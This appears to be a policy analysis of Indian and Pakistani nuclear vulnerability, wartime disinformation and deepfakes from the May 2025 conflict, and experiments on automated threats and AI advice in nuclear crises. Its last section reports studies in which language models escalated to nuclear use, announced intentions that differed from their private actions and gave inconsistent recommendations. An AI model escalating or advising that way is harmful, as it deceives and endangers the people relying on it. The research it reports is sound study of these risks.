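Rajagopalan's best evidence is that India had too few missiles to destroy Pakistan's. Using estimates from 2018, he counts 77 Pakistani missiles that India would need to destroy. Firing two missiles at each would take 154, and keeping another 20 for China would raise the total to 174, but India had about 60. India's warhead stockpile has since overtaken Pakistan's, but Pakistan now has 126 land-based missile launchers. Using two warheads on each would take 252, and India has about 190 in all.

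Rajagopalan is more convincing about what India has decided, since a serious plan to disarm Pakistan would need a larger force than India has built. But that count includes only nuclear missiles. Vijay Shankar, another former commander of India's nuclear forces, has argued that conventional weapons would be enough, and India has been adding accurate conventional missiles since May 2025. Clary and Narang think a conventional attack would need too many missiles, and that India would need the wide blast of a nuclear weapon because it would not know exactly where its targets were.

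### Finding a moving launcher

The American scholars Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that better technology is making nuclear arsenals less certain to survive an attack. Accurate missiles can destroy hardened shelters, and better surveillance makes nuclear forces harder to hide. South Asian Voices applies this argument to India and Pakistan.

Pakistan relies mostly on hiding. Its missiles travel on large trucks, which Kristensen and colleagues have sometimes been able to pick out in satellite images of garrisons. Once a truck drives away unobserved, the area it could be in grows with the square of the time since anyone last saw it:

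Area = π × (speed × time)²

After 30 minutes at 40 km/h: π × 20² ≈ 1,260 square km

After 3 hours at 40 km/h: π × 120² ≈ 45,000 square km

The area India would have to search for a mobile launcher grows with the square of the time since the launcher was last seen, so a gap six times as long means 36 times as much ground to search. India would therefore gain more from taking satellite images more often than from taking sharper ones. AI could help by checking each new image within seconds, although it might confuse a launcher with an ordinary lorry.

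Both areas are upper limits, because the truck has to follow roads, which seldom run straight. But it can also stop in a tunnel or under a bridge, where the next satellite will not detect it.

The launcher truck can keep moving while a missile is on its way. A BrahMos takes five and a quarter minutes to cover 300 km, and in that time the truck could drive 3.5 km. Even if India saw the truck at the moment of firing, the truck could be anywhere within about 39 square km when the missile arrived. A conventional missile would need to receive the truck's updated position in flight.

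The best way to shrink the search area is to keep the launcher in sight at all times. Clary and Narang describe a drone that circles a suspected storage complex and uses a radar that detects moving vehicles to follow each one that leaves. Pakistan could shoot the drone down, but placing air defence missiles around a secret site would help reveal the site.

*Emerging Technologies and the Threat to South Asian Security* reports concern that AI could allow attacks on hidden and mobile targets, which Babar and Abbasi see as a threat to the basis of nuclear deterrence. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, agree that machine learning could help locate and track launchers, but caution that a disarming strike requires their locations in real time. India would need this information for dozens of launchers at once, and its satellites do not yet cover Pakistan continuously.

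### Destroying all of them

Suppose that India attacks 50 launchers and destroys each with a probability of 0.9:

Average number of survivors: 50 × 0.1 = 5

Chance that none survives: 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5 per cent

An attack with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would therefore almost certainly leave Pakistan able to retaliate. If that chance rose to 99 per cent, the probability that no launcher survived would be about 60 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.8 per cent chance of destroying each one.

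These calculations assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. In practice, many launchers could survive for the same reason. Pakistan might learn of the attack and move them all, or India might have misunderstood how Pakistan hides them. The last row of the table shows an extreme case, with a 90% chance that India's information is perfect and it destroys every launcher, and a 10% chance that Pakistan moved them all the night before and India destroys none.

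| Assumption | Average survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that ten or more survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate outcomes, 0.9 for each launcher | 5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Separate outcomes, 0.99 for each launcher | 0.5 | 60% | Almost nil |
| One shared outcome, 0.9 for all launchers | 5 | 90% | 10% |

Each launcher faces the same odds in the first and last rows, so the average is the same, but complete success and complete failure are both far more likely in the last row. A real attack would fall somewhere between the two. Assuming that errors are independent can therefore understate both the chance that a disarming strike succeeds completely and the chance that it fails completely. Indian planners could not know beforehand how many of their errors were shared.

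The same problem affects plans to fire two missiles at each launcher. If each missile has a 0.9 chance of destroying the launcher and their errors are independent, the pair has a 0.99 chance, but the second missile adds nothing if both are aimed at the same wrong place.

### Missile defence and multiple warheads

India might hope to shoot down the few missiles that survived its first strike. Clary and Narang therefore treat India's missile defences as potentially part of such a strike, even though interceptors are defensive weapons. A system that could never stop a full Pakistani attack might stop five missiles. If it had an 80 per cent chance of stopping each one, it would have a 33 per cent chance of stopping all five (0.8⁵).

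India's defence research agency has claimed a 99.8 per cent success rate for its own system, which would raise that chance to 99 per cent. Clary and Narang did not believe the figure. They took more seriously the Russian S-400, which India was then planning to buy and can reportedly intercept Pakistan's ballistic missiles.

Geography is a bigger obstacle. Rajagopalan expected India's own system to defend only Delhi and perhaps one or two other places, but India has 61 cities of more than a million people. Pakistan could aim at the undefended ones. Even the short-range Nasr could reach Amritsar and Jammu, which lie close to the border. Rajagopalan thinks the interceptors are meant to keep India's leaders alive long enough to order retaliation, which fits India's policy of no first use. But a Pakistani planner looking at interceptors around Delhi could not tell whether that was their purpose.

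Pakistan's answer is the Ababeel, a missile whose warheads are meant to fly to separate targets. If five surviving missiles carried three warheads each, the same defence would have to stop 15 warheads, and its chance of stopping them all would fall to about 3.5 per cent. Kristensen and Korda count only a few successful Ababeel tests, with more than six years between them, and doubt that it was in service by January 2026.

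Putting several warheads on one missile also makes that missile a better target. Suppose Pakistan has 48 warheads on 48 launchers, and India has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. The chance that Pakistan loses all its warheads is about 0.6 per cent. If the same warheads are on 16 launchers, it rises to about 19 per cent. Grouping warheads this way would give Pakistan a better chance of getting past India's defences, but it would also give India more reason to attack first.

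India's Agni-V creates a similar problem, because it too can carry several warheads. One such missile could attack several Pakistani sites, and India would lose several warheads if it were destroyed on the ground. Kristensen and Korda warn that leaders who expect to lose many warheads at once may feel pressure to launch in a crisis. China has had missiles with multiple warheads for years alongside a no-first-use policy, so India's interest in them does not prove that it wants a first strike.

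### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation holds only if India attacks real launchers. During the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft flew nearly 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. Their crews believed they had destroyed about 80, but they had probably destroyed none and had instead hit decoys and vehicles such as fuel trucks. India is better prepared than they were, since it has presumably studied Pakistan's hiding places for decades. But a launcher is little more than a modified lorry, so Pakistan can build decoys cheaply.

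Pakistan can also hide weapons underground. An Indian planner who did not know the layout of a tunnel complex might have to aim a warhead at each entrance, and the site might turn out to be empty.

Pakistan's aircraft add more targets. Clary and Narang count 11 main Pakistani air bases, 24 other airfields with long runways and 43 with shorter runways that a Mirage might be able to use. Attacking each main base with two warheads and each of the other airfields with one would take 89 warheads. Pakistan's air force also practises operating from motorways.

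Submarines at sea would be even harder to find, though Pakistan has no nuclear-armed ones in service yet. When it does, most will probably be in port at any given time, and India would have a reason to attack them there early in a war. The cruise missile Pakistan is developing for them has a range of 450 km, so a submarine would have to leave Pakistani waters to strike a major Indian city.

An Indian prime minister would also have to accept the risk that one surviving warhead could destroy a city. Even a successful strike would kill huge numbers of people. Clary and Narang cite an estimate that a 10-kiloton weapon on Sargodha air base would kill just under 35,000 people, and that one large enough to destroy aircraft parked around the edge of the base would kill nearly 400,000. Nuclear strikes closer to the border would probably spread fallout into India. After the strike, India would face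 China with much of its own arsenal gone.

This suggests that Pakistan's arsenal is not very vulnerable once its launchers and aircraft have dispersed. It is most exposed in the first hours of a crisis, when dispersing it would also be most alarming.

### When fear is enough

Pakistan's leaders will base their decisions on how much of their arsenal they think India could destroy, which may differ from how much India actually could. They can see India's missiles and interceptors and read Menon's book, but they cannot see what Indian leaders privately intend. Clary and Narang consider whether India's programme might stem from scientists' ambitions or be a bluff to make Pakistan overspend. In either case, Pakistan would have much the same reason to respond.

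Pakistani analysts share this worry but do not claim that India can already disarm Pakistan. In 2022 Rabia Akhtar wrote for NUPI, a Norwegian research institute, that parity between the two countries was stable because neither had "strategic nuclear omnipotence", but that technology was making the wider balance fragile. In *Disruptive technologies and South Asia* (The News, 2025), an adviser at the Strategic Plans Division, writing in a personal capacity, worries most about a "decision-time imbalance". He imagines drone swarms following a Pakistani nuclear submarine, and wants Pakistan to preserve its ability to retaliate without matching India weapon for weapon.

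*Emerging Technologies and Southern Asian Nuclear Deterrence* (Akhtar and Sethi, 2024) examines how new technologies are driving an arms race between the region's several pairs of nuclear rivals. Akhtar is Pakistani and Sethi is Indian, so the concern is shared by analysts in both countries. Fear that nuclear forces are vulnerable is also more likely to lead to an arms race than to a sudden nuclear launch.

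In a crisis, Pakistan's natural precaution would be to move warheads out of storage, fit them to missiles and send the launchers into the countryside. Indian analysts would see much the same activity if Pakistan were preparing to fire. In 2012 a task force at an Indian think tank, whose members included a former nuclear commander, proposed treating such steps as the start of nuclear use if Pakistan intended to use the weapons. As Rajagopalan notes, the proposal was unofficial and probably had little influence. But if India adopted it, Pakistan's attempt to protect its weapons could provoke the attack it feared.

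Dispersal has other dangers. Weapons on the road are easier for militants to attack or steal than weapons in a guarded bunker. Commanders in the field are also more likely to lose contact with headquarters, which adds to the pressure to delegate authority in advance.

Firing early is a much bigger step than "use them or lose them" implies. Pakistan could expect a devastating reply from India's surviving nuclear forces, whereas the attack it feared might never come if it waited. To fire first, Pakistani leaders would have to believe that an Indian strike was imminent and likely to succeed, and that Pakistan would suffer less by going first. Vulnerability alone would not convince them of either, but an Indian attack on the Strategic Plans Division, or a false report that one had begun, might convince them of the first. They might also fire a few weapons to frighten India into stopping, without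 hoping to disarm it.

The May 2025 conflict gives some support to this more cautious view. Kristensen and colleagues found that Pakistan later sought contractors to repair several bases, including Sargodha and Masroor, which may both have nuclear roles. There is no public evidence that the damage brought Pakistan close to using a nuclear weapon. But those bases were fixed targets, and India is not known to have hunted for mobile launchers, so the conflict provides little evidence of what Pakistan would do if it began losing mobile launchers.

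Tasleem argues in *How the Bomb Failed to Deliver Security in Pakistan* that the conflict showed the limits of nuclear deterrence and turned Pakistan's attention to conventional military power. Stronger conventional forces could delay any need for nuclear weapons, but they could also tempt India to attack more Pakistani missile units early in a war, including some that might have nuclear weapons.

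### India facing China

On numbers alone, India is more exposed to China than Pakistan is to India. China would need 176 warheads, less than a third of its stockpile, to aim two at each of India's 88 land-based missile launchers. China also has far more satellites than India to search for launchers.

Even so, China would struggle to destroy every launcher. If it had an independent 0.9 probability of destroying each one, about nine would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be roughly 1 in 10,000. With a probability of 0.99 for each launcher, that chance would be 41 per cent. As with Pakistan, these figures do not account for shared errors, decoys or whether China could find the launchers.

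India's submarine adds limited protection. Clary and Narang noted in 2019 that its missiles had a range of about 750 km, too short to reach any large Chinese city from the Indian Ocean. India was developing a missile with a 3,500 km range to solve this problem.

China has less reason than India to want a disarming strike. It has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and Clary and Narang considered a conventional war between China and India unlikely. China also needs to keep weapons to deter the United States. India can doubt China's promise, much as Pakistan doubts India's, but India does not plan to use nuclear weapons to stop a Chinese invasion. So if India fears being disarmed, it can make its weapons harder to destroy without threatening to fire them early.

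This is safer for India and China than for Pakistan. Tellis (2022), in *Striking Asymmetries*, argues that changes in the three countries' arsenals complicate their rivalries but also mitigate them. For example, an Indian missile kept ready in its canister should make India less anxious about China but more threatening to Pakistan. India may explain that it built the missile with China in mind, but that is unlikely to reassure Pakistani planners. Sethi (2024), in *Southern Asia 26 Years After the Nuclear Tests Review*, points out that Pakistan, which has received nuclear and missile help from China, does not share India's suspicion of it.

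## False reports and fabricated media

During the May 2025 fighting, Indian television channels reported that India had hit a Pakistani nuclear base and illustrated the story with pictures from other wars. If Pakistan's leaders believed a false report of a disarming strike, it could raise the risk of nuclear escalation as much as a new missile would.

In a nuclear crisis, a commander who believes a false report of an attack may retaliate. Citizens who believe such a report may demand retaliation from a government that knows the report is false but fears looking weak. Many forgeries circulating at once can hide a genuine signal, such as India's message on 7 May that it would stop if Pakistan did not escalate. False news of success can persuade both sides that they have won, which may help to end a war or make the next one more likely.

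### The spokesman's false admission

On 8 May a video spread on X that appeared to show Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, regretting the loss of two JF-17 fighters. It was a deepfake, a recording altered with AI to make a real person seem to say something they did not say. Alt News' *News outlets first publish, then delete reports based on fake video* traced the footage to a press conference on 27 December 2024, where the same journalists sat in the same order in the same clothes. A detection tool classified the voice as AI-generated but the footage as mostly real.

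Another clue that the clip was fake was its use of "Operation Sindoor", India's name for its own attack, which a Pakistani general would be unlikely to use in an official statement. News18 Bangla nevertheless broadcast part of the clip, and the Times of India, The Statesman and the Free Press Journal published articles on the supposed admission. By the time Alt News checked, all four had removed or rewritten their reports.

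Corrections came within about a day. *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* (2025), in Pakistan's Express Tribune, reported that the video was fake but attributed the footage to a news conference that same Thursday. On the afternoon of 9 May, the Indian fact-checking site BOOM published an analysis by Hany Farid, a forensic expert at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Chatterjee's *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, Farid's software identified the voice as artificial, and the mouth movements did not match the sound.

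The video's likely audience was the Indian public, which was hearing reports that Pakistan had shot down Indian jets. It could hardly have misled Pakistan's air force about its own losses. Indian viewers who believed that India had inflicted similar losses on Pakistan may have wanted less revenge, so even a fake designed to humiliate Pakistan did not necessarily make escalation more likely.

### The attack on Karachi

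At about 11 pm Indian time on 8 May, a Hindu nationalist account on X declared that the whole port of Karachi was "in ashes". As evidence, other users posted film of a plane crash in Philadelphia in January 2025 and old publicity photographs of the Indian aircraft carrier *Vikrant* firing a missile. *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), published by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found that at least ten Indian news channels reported the supposed attack based on such posts.

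On 9 May the port's account on X announced heavy damage from an Indian strike. The port later said someone had hacked the account. For a while, an Indian editor looking for Pakistani confirmation of the strike could have found it in that post.

The Indian navy later said that it had prepared to strike Karachi but never did. Pakistani naval officers could see that the port was still standing, but this did not tell them whether India was about to attack it. A burst of Indian reports about a naval strike might have looked like a leak of real plans. Pakistan is not known to have acted on the reports.

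None of this material required AI to produce. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) reports that several outlets illustrated the story with an image of a 2023 naval drill, and that Kiren Rijiju, an Indian cabinet minister, shared it.

Channels including Zee News and News18 India also reported that Pakistan had arrested its army chief, Asim Munir, in a coup, and that Indian troops had taken Islamabad. The origin of the coup story is disputed. Storyboard18's *Prasar Bharati rebuts Washington Post's false coup claim, demands apology* quotes the Post's account that an Indian journalist received a WhatsApp message from Prasar Bharati, India's public broadcaster, shortly after midnight on 9 May. Prasar Bharati says it investigated and found that nobody had sent such a message.

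A coup in a nuclear-armed state at war would leave other governments unsure who controlled the weapons and whose promises to believe. The American secretary of state spoke to Munir the next morning, which would have settled for Washington whether a coup had taken place, but Indian viewers had no similar way to check.

### The rumour of a radiation leak

The rumour that India had caused a radiation leak at Kirana Hills, the suspected nuclear site near Sargodha, spread mainly after the ceasefire. Around midnight on 12 May, several large Indian accounts published nearly identical posts about a medical emergency in Pakistan. The posts used hospital photographs from the Covid-19 pandemic, and one account added a forged government letter.

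Malashenko (2025), in *'Confidential' Memo Does NOT Prove Radiation Leak In Northern Pakistan*, examined a supposed official memo that appeared on X on 13 May. The memo claimed that radiation had leaked shortly after midnight on 11 May and that Pakistan had informed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It contained spelling mistakes and inconsistencies, and the IAEA's website had no announcement of a leak.

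By 15 May, an IAEA spokesperson had said that, on the information available, there had been "no radiation leak or release from any nuclear facility in Pakistan", according to The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA* (2025). The statement did not establish whether anything had hit the hills. An Indian air marshal had already denied that India struck them.

Mathrubhumi's *Pakistan's Kirana Hill hit during Operation Sindoor* reports that Chauhan later suggested a stray loitering munition, which can fly for about two hours, had probably come down in the hills. The rumour may therefore have combined a real impact with an invented leak. This makes it harder to correct than a wholly false story, because someone who learns that India may have hit the hills could reasonably wonder whether the leak was real too.

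If the rumour had spread widely on the night of 9 May, three days would have been too long to wait for the IAEA. Pakistani officers could have tested the site for radiation themselves. But they would also have seen Indians celebrating an attack on Pakistan's arsenal, and might have mistaken an accident for the start of a disarming strike.

### How many people saw the false reports

The most widely seen false posts drew audiences in the millions. Most of the figures below come from ISD, and the stadium image is from Khan, Raj and Khan. A Community Note is a short correction that X users write and the platform attaches to a post.

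| False claim on X | What the post used | Views of one leading post | Community Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| India had ruined Rawalpindi's stadium | AI-generated image | 9.6 million | None when the researchers checked |
| India had destroyed Karachi port | Footage of the Philadelphia plane crash | 2.9 million | Within 40 minutes |
| Pakistan's government threatens a "befitting reply" | Montage with a clip from the video game *Arma III* | 2.4 million | After more than 20 hours |
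| Karachi port was in ashes | Text alone | 2 million | None |
| Pakistan's spokesman admits losing two jets | Old footage with an AI voice and altered lips | 824,800 | None |
| President Trump threatens to "erase Pakistan" | AI-altered video | 793,300 | In less than a day |

A view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, and one person can account for several. Users also recognised the Trump fake more easily than the Chaudhry one, perhaps because more of them knew how Trump speaks.

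Khan, Raj and Khan collected 1,200 false or misleading posts on several platforms. Of the 437 they examined on X, 179 came from verified accounts, whose posts the platform promotes, and only 73 carried a Community Note. Recycling pictures and video was the most common technique on both sides. The most viewed post in the table was made with AI, but people mostly did not need AI to fabricate reports of fighting.

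A later study by the Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani organisation, recorded about 1,100 posts, most of them from Indian accounts and some of them hate speech. *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) states that the study cannot measure how common disinformation was or how it affected opinion. Both studies searched for false posts, so neither can show what share of what Indians and Pakistanis read was false, or whether one country produced more false posts overall.

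### Blocking accounts and outlets

Both governments controlled what their citizens could see. India ordered X to block more than 8,000 accounts, according to The Truth International, and blocked over 1,400 web addresses during the operation. Pakistan banned some Indian YouTube channels but lifted its long-standing ban on X, reportedly so that Pakistanis could counter India's version of events.

Blocking may have stopped some fabricated reports of Pakistani victories from reaching Indians, but it also removed accurate news. India temporarily blocked The Wire after the site reported a Pakistani claim to have shot down an Indian jet, according to South Asian Voices. India had in fact lost aircraft. Channels that had falsely reported the destruction of Karachi stayed on air.

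South Asian Voices argues that the restrictions pushed people towards partisan domestic outlets. Technology researcher Prateek Waghre told Deutsche Welle, as quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, that the restrictions created "fertile ground for confusion and false narratives". This is plausible, since an Indian who could not read Pakistani accounts would miss a truthful Pakistani denial. But nobody has measured how many people changed their sources or beliefs because of the restrictions.

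The platforms' own removals were uneven. Khan and colleagues found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had taken down much of the material they documented, but every post they recorded on X was still up when they published in August 2026. YouTube and Facebook had left up false reports from established Indian news channels but removed similar content from individuals.

Publishing evidence early may work better than blocking. In the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty*, BOOM's managing editor, Jency Jacob, said that India's first press conferences initially satisfied Indian audiences by showing images of the strikes, so people felt less need to invent their own. Later official briefings often came hours after events, and television filled the gap.

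### Leaders have better sources

Pakistan's leaders could telephone Karachi port to find out whether India had destroyed it, rather than rely on posts on X. Governments can also check reports using radar, intelligence agencies and foreign contacts. No public evidence shows that either government ordered a strike in May 2025 because of a false post or television report. Brookings warns against exaggerating the effect of misinformation on military operations, which are confusing even without it.

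Leaders' better sources make it less likely that a deepfake alone could start a war, but those sources do not cover everything equally well. Leaders can quickly check what has happened to their own cities and bases, but they know much less about the damage they have done to the enemy or what the enemy plans next. Pakistan's search for satellite images of damaged Indian bases, days after the ceasefire, shows how long that uncertainty can last.

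Some officials besides Rijiju also repeated false material. A state legislator from India's ruling party shared Turkish footage as proof that India had captured a Pakistani pilot. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate about a British newspaper article praising the Pakistani air force, but Geo News' *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force* confirmed that the article did not exist. Chaudhry, the victim of the deepfake, later presented part of an Indian news clip as proof of damage to Indian airfields. The full clip was about a Pakistani airfield, according to the Indian government's fact-checkers, cited by Odisha Bytes (2025).

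An official may repeat a claim without believing it. Dar may have been deceived, while Chaudhry's staff could presumably have watched the whole clip. In a crisis, a deceived minister may give bad advice, and a minister who knowingly spreads falsehoods will find it harder to convince the other side when telling the truth. An anonymous Indian security official told The Washington Post that misinformation had been a deliberate tactic and had backfired, according to Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (2026).

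False stories also take up the forces' time. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Fake Narratives Consumed 15% of Army's Time During Operation Sindoor* (2025), Chauhan said that 15 per cent of the forces' operational bandwidth had gone to countering such stories, most of them from Pakistan. The figure is hard to interpret because "bandwidth" could mean staff hours or commanders' attention. The Wire's *Armed forces diverting resources to fight misinformation is a matter of concern* adds that many of the people responsible for the stories were in India.

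The Brookings analysis nevertheless concludes that information operations are becoming central to wartime planning, especially in Pakistan. It acknowledges that it may have been a mistake to dismiss as fashion most of the many articles on information warfare in Pakistani military journals over the past decade. Its best example is Pakistan's denial that it had attacked India on the night of 8 May. Another official claim, that India had fired missiles at Sikh areas of its own Punjab, was much cruder and seems to have been an attempt to turn Sikhs against the Indian government.

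The denial probably mattered more than any deepfake because it came from a government, concerned an event that outsiders could not immediately check, and affected whether the next Indian strike looked like retaliation or aggression.

The evidence that false reports forced leaders to act is weaker. Televised reports of a Pakistani strike on Sopore, in Indian-administered Kashmir, frightened a student in Delhi whose family lived there, and India's home ministry warned channels against dramatising the war. Such fear could turn into demands for revenge. But the Indian government had its own reasons for each round of strikes, and it accepted a ceasefire on 10 May even though some channels had been telling viewers that India would conquer Pakistan.

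### Two victories

False claims may even have made the ceasefire easier to reach. Al Majalla's *How India and Pakistan can pull back from the brink* (2025) suggested during the crisis that exaggerated successes, amplified by each country's media, could help both governments save face. A leader can stop fighting without seeming to surrender if the public believes the enemy has already been punished.

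Events after the ceasefire fit this argument fairly well. Pakistan's claims about damage to Indian air bases and India's claims about how many terrorists it killed both seem to have been greatly exaggerated, and both gave the public at home a reason to accept a halt. An article in South Asian Voices a year later noted that each government had claimed restraint as well as victory, which was unusual in their crises. Claiming both is useful because a government can present stopping as its own choice and avoid explaining why it could not continue.

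But the wish to claim victory, which allowed Pakistan to stop, can also prolong the fighting. The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026) reports Chauhan's explanation that India wanted to make the final strike so that Pakistan could not finish on a "winning note".

The benefits may also be short-lived. Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (September 2025) described the truce as fragile and said that recrimination and mistrust were lowering the threshold for another clash. Chauhan's critic in The Caravan worries about commanders who present operational mistakes as controlled successes. If Indian officers come to regard the possible hit on Kirana Hills as proof that they can fight safely near nuclear sites, they will take larger risks there next time.

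### Fakes since May 2025

Image and voice generators have improved since the conflict, and people have continued to make fakes about it. In August 2025, a deepfake showed India's air force chief, A.P. Singh, admitting that India had lost six jets and a drone. According to The Week's *Did India lose 6 jets and a Heron UAV during Operation Sindoor?* (2025), it appeared after Singh publicly said that India had shot down at least five Pakistani fighters. Another deepfake, reported by Dawn, showed India's army chief admitting the loss of six jets and 250 soldiers. Both false admissions matched Pakistani claims about Indian losses.

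These cases show that deepfakes have become routine, but they don't show that better ones deceive more people. Evidence from other wars is similar. Khan and colleagues describe a fabricated June 2025 clip of Iranian air defences hitting an Israeli jet, which an account linked to Iran's government reposted. In the later war between Iran, the United States and Israel, synthetic media again circulated alongside recycled footage and contradictory official statements. No comparable counts from 2025 and 2026 isolate the effect of newer AI generators.

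In the Chaudhry case, fact-checkers relied on lip movements that didn't match the audio and on finding the original footage. A newer fake might have accurate lip movements, and if AI generated the whole scene, there would be no original to find. Investigators would have to depend more on detection software, which newer generators may evade, and on asking the person concerned. Pakistan's military could still deny a false admission within minutes, but many Indians would not believe the denial.

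Better fakes also make genuine recordings easier to dismiss. Suppose India fired another missile by mistake, as it did in 2022, and an Indian general said so on video. Pakistani officers would have good reason to suspect a deepfake, and would need to hear the same thing from their Indian counterparts on the hotline, which Pakistani officials say India did not use in 2022.

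## Experiments on automation and AI advice in nuclear crises

Researchers have relied on surveys and simulated crises to study how automated nuclear threats and AI advice might affect a nuclear crisis. They have no real cases to study, since no government has publicly threatened to let a computer fire its nuclear weapons and no leader is known to have followed a language model's advice in a nuclear crisis. Hardly any of these AI studies have included Indian or Pakistani participants, and most of their scenarios resemble the Cold War or a Russian attack on NATO more than a clash over Kashmir.

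### Threats from an automated arsenal

A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would ruin the country that made it. Handing the decision to a computer might make the threat more convincing, much as a driver in a game of chicken gains by throwing the steering wheel out of the car. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this idea on 800 members of the British public, then about 1,060 more, and finally 117 British members of parliament.

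In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its troops. All participants first read a vague version of the warning, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon. The explicit threat left the launch decision either to President Putin or to an AI system, and the members of parliament read both of these versions.

In the first public survey, automation raised the perceived chance of a Russian nuclear launch by 12.3 percentage points and that of an accidental launch by more than 13 points. The share of respondents strongly opposed to defying Russia rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. For the second survey, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the statement that a computer would have the final say. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer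 statistically significant.

The members of parliament put the chance of a launch at about 39 per cent whether a person or a computer was in control, but they were 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, or thought that backing down from it would be easier to explain to voters.

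Much of the effect came from making the threat explicit. On a seven-point scale, members of parliament's opposition to defying Russia was 0.39 points higher when the threat was explicit and under Putin's control than when it was vague, and 0.56 points higher when it was explicit and automated. If Indian leaders reacted similarly, Pakistan could get most of the benefit by stating its nuclear threshold clearly, without automation.

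Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, expect automation to tempt states that fear that a first strike would kill their leaders, that they would quickly lose a conventional war, or that they would be the weaker side in one. Pakistan has reason to worry about all three. But automatic launch would require Pakistan to keep warheads on missiles, giving up the safety of separate storage for the sake of a threat it might never need to make.

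India might not believe the threat either. Survey respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. Indian leaders would probably lack such confirmation, and many Indians already suspect Pakistan of exaggerating nuclear danger. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a state could bluff about automation to gain the advantage without the risk.

According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), India and Pakistan are among seven nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear use. AI is therefore more likely to affect a nuclear decision by advising those people than by making the decision itself.

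### Early tests of language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which language models ran several invented countries. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Some of their reasons were absurd. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training gave "I just want to have peace in the world" as its reason for a full nuclear attack.

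In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. The models also failed to portray meaningful differences between types of opponent. The simulation had no nuclear options, so it could not show whether the models would also have been more likely than the experts to use nuclear weapons.

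Newer models are better at judging their opponents. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) found that three of them formed distinct and mostly accurate views of one another. They still made serious mistakes, often by assuming that an opponent that had held back so far would keep doing so. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave the same scenarios to human experts, so it is unclear whether newer models are still more aggressive than people.

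### Playing out a nuclear crisis

Payne's three models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more forceful one, and it told only the model whose action had been replaced that this was an accident.

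At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25 per cent of the time. The models could choose from eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but never chose one. There were three all-out nuclear attacks. Gemini chose one deliberately, and the other two were accidents that raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the top of the scale.

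GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

The scoring helps explain why the models were so aggressive. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and the size of the gain depended on the gap between the two actions. A large enough lead won the game. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but escalating was often still a good strategy. Payne's briefing also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and fond of risk, which may have encouraged dramatic moves. The briefing cannot explain everything, because the three models behaved very differently when given the same one.

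### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues gave each model a single decision instead of a long game. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about nuclear escalation, with real countries as the decision-makers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered every question five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

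No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 per cent of its escalation answers. The models recommended threats far more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of these answers. Sentences describing a threat to national survival and raising the idea of a strategic nuclear strike significantly increased nuclear recommendations from three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

Answers often changed when Jensen and colleagues repeated a question. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. If five officers separately asked the same model one of these questions, they could bring their commander contradictory advice, and each might assume that the model always gave the same answer.

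Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, had already found this problem when models wrote free-form answers. One of their simulated crises involved France, Pakistan and a border dispute with India.

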